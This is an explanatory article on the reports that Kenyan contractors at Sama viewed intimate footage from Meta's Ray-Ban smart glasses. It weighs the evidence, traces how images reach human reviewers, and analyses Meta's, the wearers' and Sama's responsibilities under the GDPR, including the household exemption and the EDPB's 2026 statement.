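# Meta's smart-glasses footage in Kenya: the questions under European data protection law

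## What the Swedish newspapers reported and which European rules it touches

The American company Meta sells smart glasses under the Ray-Ban brand. They look like ordinary glasses, but the frame holds a camera, microphones and speakers. Wearers can take photos and videos, or say "Hey Meta" to ask an assistant, Meta AI, about whatever is in front of them. Meta sold more than seven million pairs in 2025, over three times as many as the year before, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses*.

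On 27 February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that workers in Kenya were viewing some of the footage from Meta's smart glasses. The workers were data annotators, who label images, video or speech so that an AI system can learn from them. TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses say they see users’ most intimate* (2026), an early account in the African technology press, identified their employer as Sama, an outsourcing company that did this work for Meta in Nairobi. The workers said some of the footage showed people undressing, on the toilet or having sex.

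Shops in Sweden, a member of the European Union, sell the glasses, so the story involved European law from the start. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, governs what a company may do with recordings of identifiable people. The newspapers could only partly establish the facts that determine whether Meta broke this law.

### What the workers described

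The investigation is by the Kenyan freelance journalist Naipanoi Lepapa, Ahmed Abdigadir and Julia Lindblom. Svenska Dagbladet published it in English under a headline with the workers' phrase "we see everything". It opens at the top of a Nairobi hotel with a nervous man who could lose his job for being there. Daring Fireball's *Low-Wage Contractors in Kenya See What Users See While Using Meta’s AI* (2026) reproduces the passage. The man had seen videos of people going to the toilet or getting undressed, and said, "I don't think they know, because if they knew they wouldn't be recording."

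*Shocking! Meta Ray-Ban AI Smart Glasses Users Are Being Watched Having Sex* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the story is based on accounts from 32 Sama employees, nine of whom annotated videos, images and audio for Meta's AI systems. PiunikaWeb (2026) gives a consistent figure of "more than 30". All of them spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs and falling back into poverty.

The annotators drew boxes around objects, traced their outlines and labelled them so that the software could learn to tell a flower pot from a traffic sign. As Kanchwala summarises the interviews, workers described seeing wearers' partners come naked out of the bathroom, unaware that they were being filmed, and a clip that a wearer had recorded during sex. They also described bank card details that the camera had caught by accident, and wearers watching pornography. Some annotators worked with transcripts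 of conversations instead of images, a few of which were about crimes or protests.

The reporters also spoke to former Meta employees, who said that Meta is not supposed to train its AI on sensitive data, but that it can happen anyway. Meta relies on software to blur faces before an annotator sees the footage, but according to the investigation it sometimes fails, particularly in difficult light. This matters because people wear the glasses indoors and at night.

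In Sweden, the journalists also visited ten opticians and other glasses retailers in Gothenburg and Stockholm and asked where the recordings go. Several shop assistants did not know, and one confidently gave a wrong answer, "Nothing is shared with them. You have full control." The journalists then analysed the network traffic of the Meta AI app, the glasses' companion phone app, and found that the phone was in constant contact with Meta's servers.

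### How far the testimony goes

It is hardly in dispute that human review, meaning the viewing or labelling of recordings by people, took place in Nairobi. Meta reserves the right in its terms of service to have people look at what users share with Meta AI, and it has not denied that contractors do so. Separate reporting supports this. In *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, Arends (2026) interviewed a Sama worker under the name of Grace, who worked from ten at night to six in the morning while a Meta tracking system recorded her productivity and bathroom breaks. Arends also describes Sama as a supplier of trainers for the AI in the Ray-Ban glasses.

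The only evidence of the intimate content is testimony, but it is fairly good testimony. Several people gave similar accounts, with details that fit a camera worn on the face and few other sources. They had something to lose by talking and no obvious gain. Relations between Meta, Sama and Sama's Nairobi staff were bad long before 2026, which could have influenced what people told reporters. AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers in* reports that Meta and Sama have been in court since 2022 with former content moderators, who screened Facebook posts for violence and abuse, and that some 200 of them are seeking $1.6 billion. But that dispute does not explain why workers would invent footage of naked spouses and bank cards, and Meta did not call the descriptions false.

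Only nine of the 32 workers worked on "Meta's AI systems", a wider category than the glasses. The other 23 worked on other projects, so they can speak about how Sama treats its staff, and perhaps about what colleagues told them, but not at first hand about Meta's material. The nine are also a small fraction of the workforce: Sama later laid off 1,108 people in Nairobi, most of whom had worked on the Meta contract. Their accounts cannot establish how common intimate clips were, and these may have turned up daily or a few times a year. The frequency makes no difference to the people in the clips, but a regulator needs it to judge whether Meta's filters were adequate.

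The reporters had no access to Meta's servers, to the filter that is supposed to remove or blur sensitive material, or to the queue of clips on the annotators' screens. They could analyse the traffic leaving a phone, which shows that an app is contacting a server, but they could not use it to follow an image from the server to a desk in Nairobi. An app may also contact its maker's server for reasons unrelated to footage. The link between the Swedish and Kenyan halves of the investigation is therefore an inference, reasonable given Meta's terms, but nobody has published a clip, file record or labelling instruction that would confirm it.

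The later coverage is not independent confirmation, because most of the outlets that took up the story in March relied on the same interviews. Details also changed as the story passed from one outlet to the next. The Next Web writes that the footage "was not anonymised before review" and that workers could see faces, bodies and documents. The Swedish newspapers found, more narrowly, that Meta blurs faces but the blurring sometimes fails. Their version is safer to reason from, and it agrees with what Meta has said about its process.

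The European case depends on whether any of this footage showed people in the EU, and nothing public proves that it did. The accounts of the clips do not include the country where they were filmed. The workers spoke of videos, and UploadVR, which covers headsets and smart glasses, noted that the feature most likely to send video to Meta, a continuous conversation mode named Live AI, was available in the United States and Canada. If the worst clips came from Live AI, most of them probably came from North American homes.

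That argument applies only to Live AI, though. Asking the assistant an ordinary question about something in view also sends Meta an image, so a European wearer could have supplied a still picture without having Live AI. A wearer from Toronto could also have recorded footage while visiting Stockholm. It seems more likely than not that some European material reached annotators, because Meta sells the glasses in Europe and has announced no rule that keeps European images out of human review, but this is still a guess. Meta could check its own records, which should include the country of each account whose images went to Sama.

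### The companies' replies and the end of the contract

Meta said that contractors sometimes review what people share with Meta AI, and that it first filters this material to protect privacy, for instance by blurring faces. In March, Fortune (2026) reported on the investigation and the American lawsuit that quickly followed it, adding that the footage comes from users who opt in to sharing data for AI training. Kanchwala notes that Meta did not reply directly to the central allegation that naked and sexual footage had got through to annotators.

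The opt-in is contested. The Decoder, a German news site on AI, found two different arrangements in the terms. Meta keeps voice recordings for product improvement only if the user actively agrees. But the assistant automatically processes speech, text, images and sometimes video to work, Meta may share those data with third parties, and the user cannot turn the processing off. Both statements can be true if they concern different data or different uses. Much of the legal analysis depends on which of them covers the clips in Nairobi, and Meta did not clarify this in its short public answer.

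IBTimes UK's *Meta Cuts Off 1,000 Kenyan Contractors After They Reportedly Saw People Have* reports that Meta paused its work with Sama while it looked into the concerns. Meta then ended the contract. On 16 April, 48 days after the Swedish publication, Sama announced that it had received formal notice from Meta and issued redundancy notices to 1,108 employees. According to The Next Web, the employees had six days' notice.

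Meta and Sama explain the end of their contract differently. Meta said Sama "don't meet our standards" but would not say which standards or when it had made that judgment. Sama said it was "surprised and disappointed" and that nobody had told it of any failing beforehand. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reports that Sama also tried unsuccessfully to save the jobs by persuading Meta to change its mind. In Sama's statement, its country lead, Annepeace Alwala, more mildly attributed the loss to the way "client programmes evolve".

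A third explanation comes from Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement. He alleges that Meta was punishing the workers for talking, and that the standards in question were "standards of secrecy". Meta has not responded to this. The Next Web reports that Sama's contracts typically contained non-disclosure agreements. This gives the allegation some support, because a client that expects confidentiality might well regard 32 interviews as a breach of its standards. The timing is equally consistent with Meta retaliating, discovering a real problem at a supplier and acting on it, or merely wanting the headlines to stop. Without Meta's notice to Sama, it is impossible to tell which explanation is right.

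The reason matters somewhat under European law. If Meta's complaint was that Sama handled the footage badly, Meta has effectively admitted sending people's recordings to a company that could not be trusted with them, and the GDPR holds Meta responsible for that choice. If the complaint was about leaks to the press, it is not evidence of how either company treated the people on film.

Authorities in Britain and Kenya also began asking questions within weeks. In the United States, the lawsuit accusing Meta of misleading buyers about privacy now also covers people filmed by other people's glasses, Fortune (2026) reported in September. That suit rests on American law and will not settle any question under the GDPR, but documents released in court could fill some of the gaps in the European evidence.

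### The GDPR in outline

The GDPR has applied in every EU country since May 2018. It covers the "processing" of personal data, which includes collecting, storing, watching, labelling and deleting it.

Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, including images and voices. A clip in which a woman's face is blurred is still personal data if she can be identified from her voice, her home or the name on her bank card. So Meta's blurring, even when it works, does not by itself exempt footage from data protection law.

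Under European data protection law, the controller is the person or company that decides why and how personal data are used, and it has most of the legal obligations. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and on its instructions. A controller may hire only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of handling the data lawfully, and must bind them by contract.

Every use of personal data needs at least one of the six legal bases in Article 6, such as consent or legitimate interests. Legitimate interests allows necessary processing unless the affected person's interests or rights outweigh it. Special-category data, which include data on health and sex life, also need an exception under Article 9, which otherwise forbids their use. Bank details are not special-category data, although their misuse can cause harm.

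A transfer means sending personal data to a country outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), and letting someone there view the data on a screen can also count. Transfers are simplest when the European Commission has issued an adequacy decision, a finding that the country's protection of personal data is essentially equivalent to the EU's. The Decoder pointed out that Kenya had no such decision when the story broke. Without one, a company has to provide its own safeguards, usually by contract.

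The principles in Article 5 apply to all of this. Transparency means that people can find out, in plain terms, who is using their data and what for. Under purpose limitation, a company that collects an image to answer a question about a plant may not then use it for an incompatible purpose. Data minimisation limits the company to the data its purpose requires, so Meta should not show anyone the person standing in a kitchen if it can teach its software to recognise the kitchen without doing so.

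Article 5 also requires the controller to be able to demonstrate that it complies, which changes how the journalists' evidence should be weighed. The reporters had to give an authority good reason to ask questions, but they did not have to prove a violation. Once the authority asks, Meta must produce the records.

### The questions in order

A data protection officer or regulator who took up the case would work through seven questions in order, because an early answer can make a later question unnecessary.

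1. What left the glasses, and did a person look at it? If a recording stayed on the wearer's phone, Meta has nothing to justify. If it reached Meta, the assessor needs to know which feature sent it and which setting, if any, allowed human review.
2. Who is responsible? The candidates are the wearer, Meta and Sama. The wearer may fall under the household exemption, the rule that the GDPR does not cover purely personal or household activity. That would not excuse a company further down the line.
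3. On what legal basis did Meta use wearers' recordings to train AI? Answering a wearer's question and training a product on it are separate uses, and each needs its own ground.
4. Was the footage special-category data? Sex on film seems an easy case. Nudity in a bathroom is harder than it looks.
5. What did Meta owe the bystanders, meaning everyone other than the wearer whom the glasses captured? They accepted no terms and touched no settings, and many of them will never learn that a recording exists.
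6. Could the footage lawfully go to Kenya? The assessor has to find out which company sent it and which received it, since Sama has its headquarters in San Francisco and its annotators in Nairobi, and what protected the data once they arrived.
7. Who can decide? In a cross-border case against Meta the lead authority is the Irish Data Protection Commission, whatever the Swedish origin of the story, and the other national authorities have a say in the result.

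## How a recording gets from the glasses to a human reviewer

A few spoken words can determine whether a picture taken with the glasses stays with the wearer or goes to Meta. Laptop Mag's *The best smart glasses you can buy just got a lot creepier* reports a Meta spokesperson's explanation from May 2025 that Meta collects voice prompts for training only if they use Meta AI. "Hey Meta, take a picture" does not count as using Meta AI, but "Hey Meta, what kind of car is this?" does. The question about the car is a visual query, which makes the glasses capture an image and send it to Meta for an answer.

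Meta sets out the rules in a supplement to its general privacy policy, and the text varies by country. In the version for Iceland, which is outside the EU but applies the GDPR, Meta says it collects photos and videos from the glasses when the wearer has switched on cloud processing, uses them with Meta AI, or uploads them to a service such as Facebook or Instagram. Swedish wearers probably have much the same text. The version for Iceland took effect on 5 March 2026, six days after the Swedish newspapers published their investigation, so an earlier version applied to everything the workers had described.

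The table covers the main ways of using the glasses. The details come mostly from Meta, and outsiders have tested few of them.

| Use | What reaches Meta | What the wearer can switch off | How long Meta keeps it | Can people review it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photo or video | Data such as the time of capture, but not the picture | Nothing to switch off for the picture | Does not apply to the picture | No, according to Meta |
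| Cloud media | Photos and videos | Cloud processing, in the app | 30 days | Meta rules out AI training; review for other reasons is unclear |
| Post or live stream on Facebook or Instagram | Whatever the wearer posts or streams | The wearer decides each time | Depends on the service | Yes, by moderators |
| Voice command | Speech, background sound and a transcript | Storage of recordings (in Europe) | Up to a year under the Indian and US notices | Yes, if storage is on |
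| Visual query | The picture, the question and sometimes a general location | Meta AI as a whole, but not review by itself | No fixed period in the wearables section of the policy | Yes |
| Live AI, reported only in the US and Canada | Continuous video and sound | The wearer starts and stops each session | The wearer can delete transcripts | Yes, according to press reports |

### Photos and videos outside Meta AI

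An ordinary photo stays on the glasses until the wearer imports it into the Meta AI app. The app then removes it from the glasses and saves it in the phone's photo library, according to Meta's *How media storage works with AI glasses*. UploadVR states categorically that neither Meta nor its subcontractors look at these pictures or train AI on them.

The constant contact that the Swedish journalists observed between the phone and Meta's servers is consistent with this. In a disclosure under the EU's Data Act, a law on access to data from connected products, Meta (2025) states that it collects data about the glasses' performance, use and surroundings "on a continual basis" while they are connected to the app. That would produce steady traffic even if the wearer never took a photo. Meta sets no fixed retention period for these data and decides case by case how long it needs them.

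During setup, Meta also asks wearers whether they want to share "Additional Data" about how they use the glasses. Meta says this data does not include photos and videos, so declining to share it does not stop Meta from receiving the pictures that go with visual queries.

Cloud media is a separate setting, which some functions need, such as sending a photo to a friend by voice. According to Meta's *Learn more about cloud media on AI glasses*, Meta stores the files for 30 days and then deletes them automatically. Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* adds that deleting a picture from the app's gallery also deletes the cloud copy. Meta told users that it does not train its AI on their photos and videos, whether or not cloud media is on, so data annotators should not see these files.

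Autocapture, which needs cloud media, lets the glasses choose when to take photos. Meta's *How to use autocapture on AI glasses* describes a continuous series of low-resolution images that Meta AI analyses to work out what is happening. The page recommends sessions of 15 to 30 minutes. Anyone who walks into the room could appear in these images. Where Meta offers autocapture, an assessor should ask whether the promise about "photos and videos" also covers these preliminary images, which the wearer may never see.

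A different group of reviewers may see a recording if it is posted to Facebook or Instagram. Sunglass Hut's *Privacy on Meta AI glasses*, a set of answers for shop staff, explains that Meta uses automated systems and human reviewers to enforce its rules on nudity and harassment on those platforms. The Nairobi workers described different work, labelling objects and checking the assistant's answers, so the clips they saw probably did not come from moderation.

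### What happens when a wearer asks Meta AI

Meta brought the assistant to European glasses in stages. On 23 April 2025, it began giving spoken answers to general questions in Sweden and six other countries, according to Reuters' *Meta expands AI access on Ray-Ban smart glasses in Europe* (2025). It could not yet answer Swedish wearers' questions about what they were looking at. In an announcement updated that April, Meta (2024) promised this feature for the following week in all the EU countries it supported. Swedish wearers could therefore ask such questions from about the end of April 2025.

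When the wearer asks such a question, the glasses take a picture, and Meta receives it with the speech and a transcript. Meta may also use the wearer's general location to improve the answer. Under the European policy, the assistant is optional, and someone who never turns it on sends Meta no visual queries. UploadVR found no way for wearers who do use it to opt out of human review of their pictures. Apple made human review of Siri conversations opt-in after a similar scandal in 2019, and Google lets Gemini users opt out.

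Meta treats voice recordings differently, with rules that depend on where the wearer lives. Wearers in Europe can choose whether Meta stores their recordings to improve its products. The assistant works either way, but if storage is on, "trained reviewers" may work with the recordings and Meta may share them with outside vendors. Gizchina's *Ray-Ban Meta Glasses Have a SERIOUS Privacy Problem You Should Know About* (2026) reports that American wearers lost this choice in April 2025 and can now only delete recordings afterwards. MacRumors' *Meta Now Collects More Data From Ray-Bans to Bolster AI* (2025) quotes Meta's email about the change, which also told customers that Meta AI's use of the camera was always enabled unless they turned off "Hey Meta". That email is not evidence of how the settings work in Europe.

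The retention periods for voice come from notices for countries outside Europe. Under the American version of the *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), Meta keeps recordings and transcripts for up to a year. If its systems detect that the wearer did not mean to activate the assistant, it labels the recording a "false wake" and deletes it within 90 days of detection. The Indian version of the *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025) sets the same periods but gives the wearer separate switches for storing transcripts, which is on by default, and sound, which is off by default. The Indian version is closer to the European arrangement because storing sound is optional, but Meta may keep European recordings for a different length of time.

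These differences may explain the conflicting reports about whether wearers had opted in. Europeans have one opt-in for voice recordings and another for Additional Data. The most serious allegations concern pictures, and neither opt-in covers a picture that accompanies a question, such as one about a plant.

### What Meta tells Europeans about training on their pictures

The wearables section of the March 2026 policy lists the ways Meta improves its products, which include using Additional Data, bug reports about wrist devices and location data from navigation. Elsewhere the section covers voice recordings, and it mentions human reviewers only in connection with voice. The only use it mentions for pictures sent to Meta AI is providing the service.

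The British text, in a version effective from 12 October 2026, is more direct. Meta (2026) tells wearers in one sentence that it may use photos, videos and transcripts from Meta AI to improve its products, "including AI at Meta". This wording does not bind Meta's Irish company in its dealings with a Swedish customer, because Britain is outside the EU and has its own data protection law. The British text also allows Meta to process live captions and translations on its servers, whereas the March text for Iceland limits that processing to the glasses and the app.

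Meta may have left training on pictures out of the European text because it did not use European pictures for training, or because it relied on its general privacy policy, which the supplement extends and does not replace. Sunglass Hut's answers for staff support the second explanation. In an answer about the version of the assistant that handles images as well as speech, the retailer says Meta has been using Europeans' interactions to improve its AI since 27 May 2026. The year may be a mistake for 2025, when Meta began training on European users' data more widely. The answer lists chat messages, questions and AI-generated images as examples of interactions, but does not mention pictures from the camera.

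If Meta started training on visual queries from Europe in May 2025, it could have used queries from Sweden for nine months before the newspapers published. If it started in May 2026, any European pictures in Nairobi the previous winter were there before the announced start, and Meta would need another explanation for them. Meta should be able to settle the date with a dated copy of the notice it sent to users.

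Meta has also changed its general policy since the scandal. ConductAtlas, which automatically tracks companies' terms, recorded an update on 23 July 2026 about personalised AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks for the user). An assessor has to match each recording to the policy text in force on the day it was captured, because Meta cannot rely on a later explanation to show what it had told the wearer by that day.

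### Continuous video

According to Meta's *How to use live AI on AI glasses*, the camera and microphone stay on throughout a Live AI session so that the assistant can follow what the wearer sees. The wearer can stop the session by voice or by holding the touchpad, and can later delete the transcripts. Sunglass Hut says the recording light stays on until the session pauses or ends.

In *Meta's smart glasses raise privacy alarms as data labelers review intimate recordings*, Jacobs attributes the Nairobi material to this feature and writes of "hours of raw footage". The feature would fit the workers' accounts of videos better than visual queries do, since UploadVR describes a visual query as a single captured frame. If Jacobs is right, much of the video came from North America.

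Video from European wearers could also reach the review queue by at least one route other than Live AI. Meta's policy for Iceland covers both photos and videos that wearers "submit" to Meta AI, so someone could record a video in the ordinary way and then give it to the assistant. It is unknown whether many people do this. An assessor therefore cannot assume that every video in the queue came from Live AI, or that European wearers sent only stills.

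### How intimate footage could enter the stream

The simplest explanation requires no fault. When a wearer asks about an object, the glasses send Meta the whole view, including any people the wearer has not noticed or has forgotten about. Meta's own description of visual queries is enough to show that this can happen.

Accidental activation is also well documented, at least for sound. Meta's 90-day rule for false wakes is evidence that the glasses sometimes mishear people. UploadVR explains how an error could also produce a picture. When visual queries arrived in early 2024, the wearer had to say "look and tell me" to use the camera. Late that year, Meta changed the assistant so that it could infer from an ordinary question whether it needed a picture. The glasses can now mishear "Hey Meta" in a bedroom conversation, treat the next words as a question about something in view, and capture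 a frame.

The same change affects people who activate the assistant on purpose but phrase their question loosely. A wearer who expects a spoken answer may not realise that a word like "this" can set off the camera. The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards* quotes a similar concern from Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at NOYB, a Vienna organisation that has brought several cases against Meta. Sardeli thinks users may not know that the camera is recording when they speak to the assistant, and that the content of the videos strongly suggests this. The inference is reasonable, though some people record intimate scenes knowingly. No published log links any of the Nairobi clips to a false wake or a misunderstood question.

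Footage from glasses left lying around is harder to explain. Gizchina retells the case of a man who left his pair recording in a bedroom, where his wife came in and undressed. A single visual query would not have kept filming after he left, so some continuous mode must have been running. An ordinary video recording should have stayed on his devices. Live AI could explain the footage if the couple lived in North America. He could also have shared the video with Meta AI afterwards, although it is hard to see why he would.

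Deliberate recordings are also hard to reconcile with Meta's account. Workers described a clip that a wearer had made during sex, which someone would normally film with the video function. Meta says such files go to the phone and no further. If an annotator saw the clip, then either the wearer used it with Meta AI or recorded it during a Live AI session, or Meta's account is wrong.

Meta's records could show which of these possibilities is correct. Each clip in the annotators' queue should have a record of when it was captured and by which feature. A record of a visual query or a Live AI session would support Meta. A private video unconnected to the assistant would undermine Meta's central assurance, and the problem would extend to wearers who had never asked Meta AI anything.

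Meta's other answer is the light on the front of the glasses, which comes on whenever the camera captures an image. The light cannot warn a wearer who has put the glasses down and left the room, and it may not adequately warn the people being filmed either. The Hamburg data protection authority found that the glasses give people too little notice that someone is recording them, according to MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026).

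### From Meta's servers to an annotator's screen

Human reviewers see only part of what Meta receives. UploadVR reports that contractors rate a portion of the assistant's responses for accuracy and usefulness. eWeek's *Meta AI Glasses Footage Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments* reports that they also read transcripts to check whether the assistant correctly answered questions about what was in the glasses' view. A reviewer checking an answer about a plant needs to see the plant, but it is less clear why they need to see the rest of the room.

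Meta has not explained how it chooses the images and videos that contractors review. A random sample would contain whatever wearers filmed. A sample of the assistant's failures might contain more dark rooms and accidental pictures, because those are hard for software to interpret. Meta's blurring also tends to fail in those conditions. This is speculation, but an authority could test it by asking Meta how it selects the material.

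Meta gives blurred faces and number plates as examples of its filtering. Even if the blurring worked every time, it would leave a naked body visible. In its public replies, Meta has not described a filter that recognises nudity and removes the picture from the queue. Meta lists more protections for voice recordings in its notices, where it says it changes the pitch of the voice and limits reviewers to the information they need for the task.

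The Guardian published its own investigation of the glasses on 6 August 2026. Gizchina cites it for the point that images sent to Meta AI can reach human reviewers, then cites the workers' accounts from the Swedish investigation. Gizchina's article therefore supports the claim that reviewers can see images sent to the assistant, but it is not a second, independent source of testimony about intimate clips.

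### An invented example from Malmö

In an invented example, a wearer in Malmö looks at a plant on the bedroom windowsill one evening in January 2026 and asks, "Hey Meta, what kind of plant is this?" The wearer's partner is undressing beside the window. The glasses photograph both the plant and the partner, and Meta AI names the plant. Some days later the picture appears on a reviewer's screen at Sama in Nairobi, though neither the wearer nor the partner ever learns this. Software has blurred the partner's face but not the body or the room. The reviewer draws a box around the plant and labels it.

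No such case is known. The steps in the invented example have very different support:

1. The wearer can ask the question. This is documented, since Meta announced visual queries for its supported EU countries in April 2025.
2. The picture goes to Meta. Meta's policy documents this, and the question closely resembles the one about the car that its spokesperson used as an example.
3. The partner is in the picture. This is an assumption, but an undemanding one in a shared bedroom.
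4. Meta keeps the picture after answering and selects it for review. Meta admits that it does this with some images. That it did so with images from EU accounts in January 2026 is an assumption, and the uncertain starting date for European training makes it weaker.
5. The filter blurs the face and leaves the body visible. This matches Meta's description of its filter and the workers' accounts of what they saw, but the result in this picture is invented.
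6. The picture goes to Nairobi. Sama was still working for Meta that January, but nobody has shown that Swedish pictures were in the work Sama received.
7. A reviewer labels the plant. Workers have described this kind of task, though not this picture.

The fourth and sixth steps are the weak ones. Meta could refute this account by showing either that it deleted European pictures once the assistant had answered or that it kept European accounts out of the material for Sama. A single entry in Meta's logs matching a Swedish account to a Sama task would suggest that European pictures did reach Sama.

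## Who is responsible: the wearer, Meta and the contractor

If a picture from Sweden did reach Nairobi, the wearer, Meta and Sama had all handled it, and each could blame another. The wearer could say that Meta's software triggered the photo, Meta could say that the wearer chose to use the assistant, and Sama could say that it only followed Meta's orders.

Under the GDPR, responsibility for each operation on the footage depends on who decided that operation's purpose and means. In 2019 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied the same test to Fashion ID, a German online clothes shop that had put Facebook's Like button on its website. The court held the shop jointly responsible with Facebook for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards.

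For a private wearer who asks Meta AI about something at home, the likeliest result is this:

| Stage | Wearer | Meta | Sama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Exempt | Probably controller, because its assistant operates the camera | No role |
| Upload | Exempt | Controller | No role |
| AI answer | Exempt | Controller | No role |
| Human review | No part in the decision | Controller | Processor, if it keeps to Meta's instructions |
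| Training | No part in the decision | Controller | Processor for the labelling |

Responsibility is least settled at the capture stage. With a visual query, the wearer asks the question, but Meta's software determines whether to use the camera. If the glasses activate by mistake, the wearer has made no decision, so only Meta could be responsible.

### The household exemption

Without the exemption for purely personal activities in Article 2(2)(c), people would need a legal basis to keep an address book or photograph a birthday party.

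The Court of Justice first set limits on the household exemption in a Swedish case. In 1998 Bodil Lindqvist, who taught confirmation classes, set up web pages about herself and 18 parish colleagues. She described their jobs and hobbies and mentioned that one of them had injured her foot and was working half-time. A Swedish court fined her, and the appeal court referred the case to the Court of Justice. In 2003 the Court held that the exemption did not apply, even though her motives were harmless. It covers only private and family life, which does not include putting people's data on the internet for an indefinite number of readers.

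František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, fixed a camera under his eaves after someone repeatedly broke his windows. It continuously recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. He did not publish the footage, but it helped the police find two suspects, one of whom challenged the filming. In 2014 the Court of Justice ruled that the household exemption did not apply, because the camera covered public space and so pointed outwards from his private setting. It added that his interest in protecting his home and family could still justify the recording. A person who loses the exemption can therefore still film lawfully if they comply with the GDPR.

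### What the European authorities decided in October 2026

On 13 October 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, adopted Statement 1/2026. This *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) applies these rulings to glasses. The board treats wearers as exempt if they share a photo or video only with a relative or friend, or use the glasses for personal translation in a private context. Wearers are not exempt if they post the footage on a public social media account or use the glasses for official, professional or political activities. They then become controllers, alone or jointly with others, and have to inform the people they film. The board wants authorities to read the exemption narrowly and judge each case on its circumstances. It also warns that criminal law can apply to an exempt wearer.

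These examples do not settle the case of a wearer who films strangers in the street and keeps the video. In the statement, the test for shared footage is who receives it. The EDPB's press release gives the example of someone who "records a video of family members or friends", which concerns who is in the footage.

National authorities fill this gap differently. According to IMY's *Smart glasses*, the Swedish authority compares the glasses to a phone camera and applies the GDPR to private wearers when they share footage with a wider audience. Luxembourg's authority is stricter. According to CNPD's *Smart glasses*, filming passers-by in public is likely to bring the wearer under the GDPR, and a private person would then have serious difficulty finding a legal basis. Hamburg's authority goes further and also denies the exemption to wearers who allow Meta to train its AI, according to Krempl's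 *Smart Glasses and the GDPR* (2026).

The German law firm Noerr thinks the stricter authorities have interpreted Ryneš too broadly. Noerr's *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces* points out that the case concerned a fixed camera watching one area continuously and indiscriminately, whereas people use glasses on the move, occasionally and socially. The firm also relies on the wording of Article 2(2)(c), which refers to an activity's purpose and does not mention its location. Someone filming a holiday memory has the same purpose whether the camera is in a phone or a pair of glasses. Noerr would also consider how far society accepts a practice, so parents could film a school performance, but voyeuristic recordings and the targeted filming of individuals would fall outside the exemption.

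A later ruling gives Noerr some support. In 2019 the Court of Justice denied the exemption to Sergejs Buivids, a Latvian who had filmed police officers with a handheld camera, because he had put the video on YouTube without restricting access. The EDPB also cites Ryneš only for the narrow reading of the exemption and does not say that filming in public is enough to lose it. But the reasoning in Ryneš is not limited to cameras fixed to a wall, and Noerr concedes that social acceptance is not a separate legal test in the GDPR. Noerr's distinction works well for a short holiday clip but is much weaker for a wearer who walks through town with the camera running, which comes close to the continuous recording that the Court objected to in Ryneš.

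### Why the exemption does not cover Meta

Even if Noerr is right about wearers, the exemption does not cover Meta, because it applies only to a "natural person", meaning a human being. Recital 18, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, adds that the regulation still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for private activities.

The EDPB looks at what a company does with the data, because providing the means does not by itself make it a controller. A firm that sells a camera and never receives a picture does not process personal data. In the EDPB's example, which closely matches a visual query, a provider analyses an image from the glasses, with other people in it, to answer the wearer's question about the surroundings. The board says such a provider may be a controller, alone or jointly.

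Meta could argue that it is only a processor when it answers a question, because it is working for the wearer, as a storage company does when it keeps someone's files. The argument has some force, since the wearer asks the question and wants the answer. But Meta chooses the model, the servers, the retention period and how much of the scene to send. It has also accepted the role of controller. Sunglass Hut, in its answers for shop staff, identifies Meta as the controller of personal data from the glasses and the app. The argument fails for review and training, because Meta chose those purposes for its own benefit.

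The EDPB also says that controllers "should not rely on the users' actions" to meet their own obligations, such as informing other people in the picture. By contrast, earlier official guidance from Norway and France had largely put the onus on citizens to behave decently, according to *A view from Brussels*, a commentary from the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. Sunglass Hut tells its staff that users are responsible for getting people's consent before they take a photo or video. That may be sound advice to a customer, but it does not relieve Meta of any duty it has towards the person in the picture.

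On 2 October 2026 Norway's data protection authority fined Xandr, an advertising technology company, €8.6 million for using data from the dating app Grindr (Europrivacy, 2026). Xandr had relied on consent that Grindr collected, and that consent was invalid. The authority held that each joint controller must check for itself that consent is valid and covers its own processing. Meta would be in a weaker position than Xandr if it relied on wearers to obtain consent, since an exempt wearer has no duty under the GDPR to do so.

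The statement is limited evidence against Meta. The board calls its contents preliminary reflections, and Rijo (2026), in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers to meet GDPR*, notes that the statement does not bind any specific company and names no manufacturer. It also came more than seven months after the newspapers' investigation, but the timing does little to help Meta because recital 18 has been part of the GDPR from the start.

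SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026) quotes the board's view that valid consent from bystanders would be difficult to obtain and that consent given after a recording would be invalid. The board also thinks companies would find it "particularly difficult" to justify AI training by legitimate interests, given how little bystanders know.

### When wearer and Meta share responsibility

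Two parties are joint controllers when they jointly determine the purposes and means of processing. Article 26 requires them to agree who does what and to make the essence of the agreement available to the people concerned. Those people can exercise their rights against either party.

Using Meta's service is not enough to make a wearer a joint controller. In a 2018 case about Facebook pages, the Court of Justice said that merely using a social network does not make someone jointly responsible for the network's processing. But it held the operator of a business page jointly responsible because the operator helped determine what visitor statistics Facebook produced.

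People who wear the glasses for work are therefore the most likely joint controllers with Meta. An estate agent who asks Meta AI about the contents of a client's house sends the picture to Meta for a professional purpose. The agent and Meta could share responsibility for capturing and uploading it. Following Fashion ID, the agent would not normally be responsible for Meta's later use of the picture for training, unless the agent had some influence over that use.

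### Which Meta company, and which contractor

The name Meta covers more than one company. A 2025 copy of Meta's *Privacy Policy* names Meta Platforms Ireland Limited, in Dublin, as the data controller. In its Data Act disclosure, Meta also names this company as the holder of data from the glasses and says it shares information, infrastructure and technology with other Meta companies. The parent company is Meta Platforms, Inc., in California. Meta's (2025) Irish terms for testing early versions of its wearables, last modified that September, name "Meta Platforms, Inc. and/or Meta Platforms Ireland Limited" as the contracting party.

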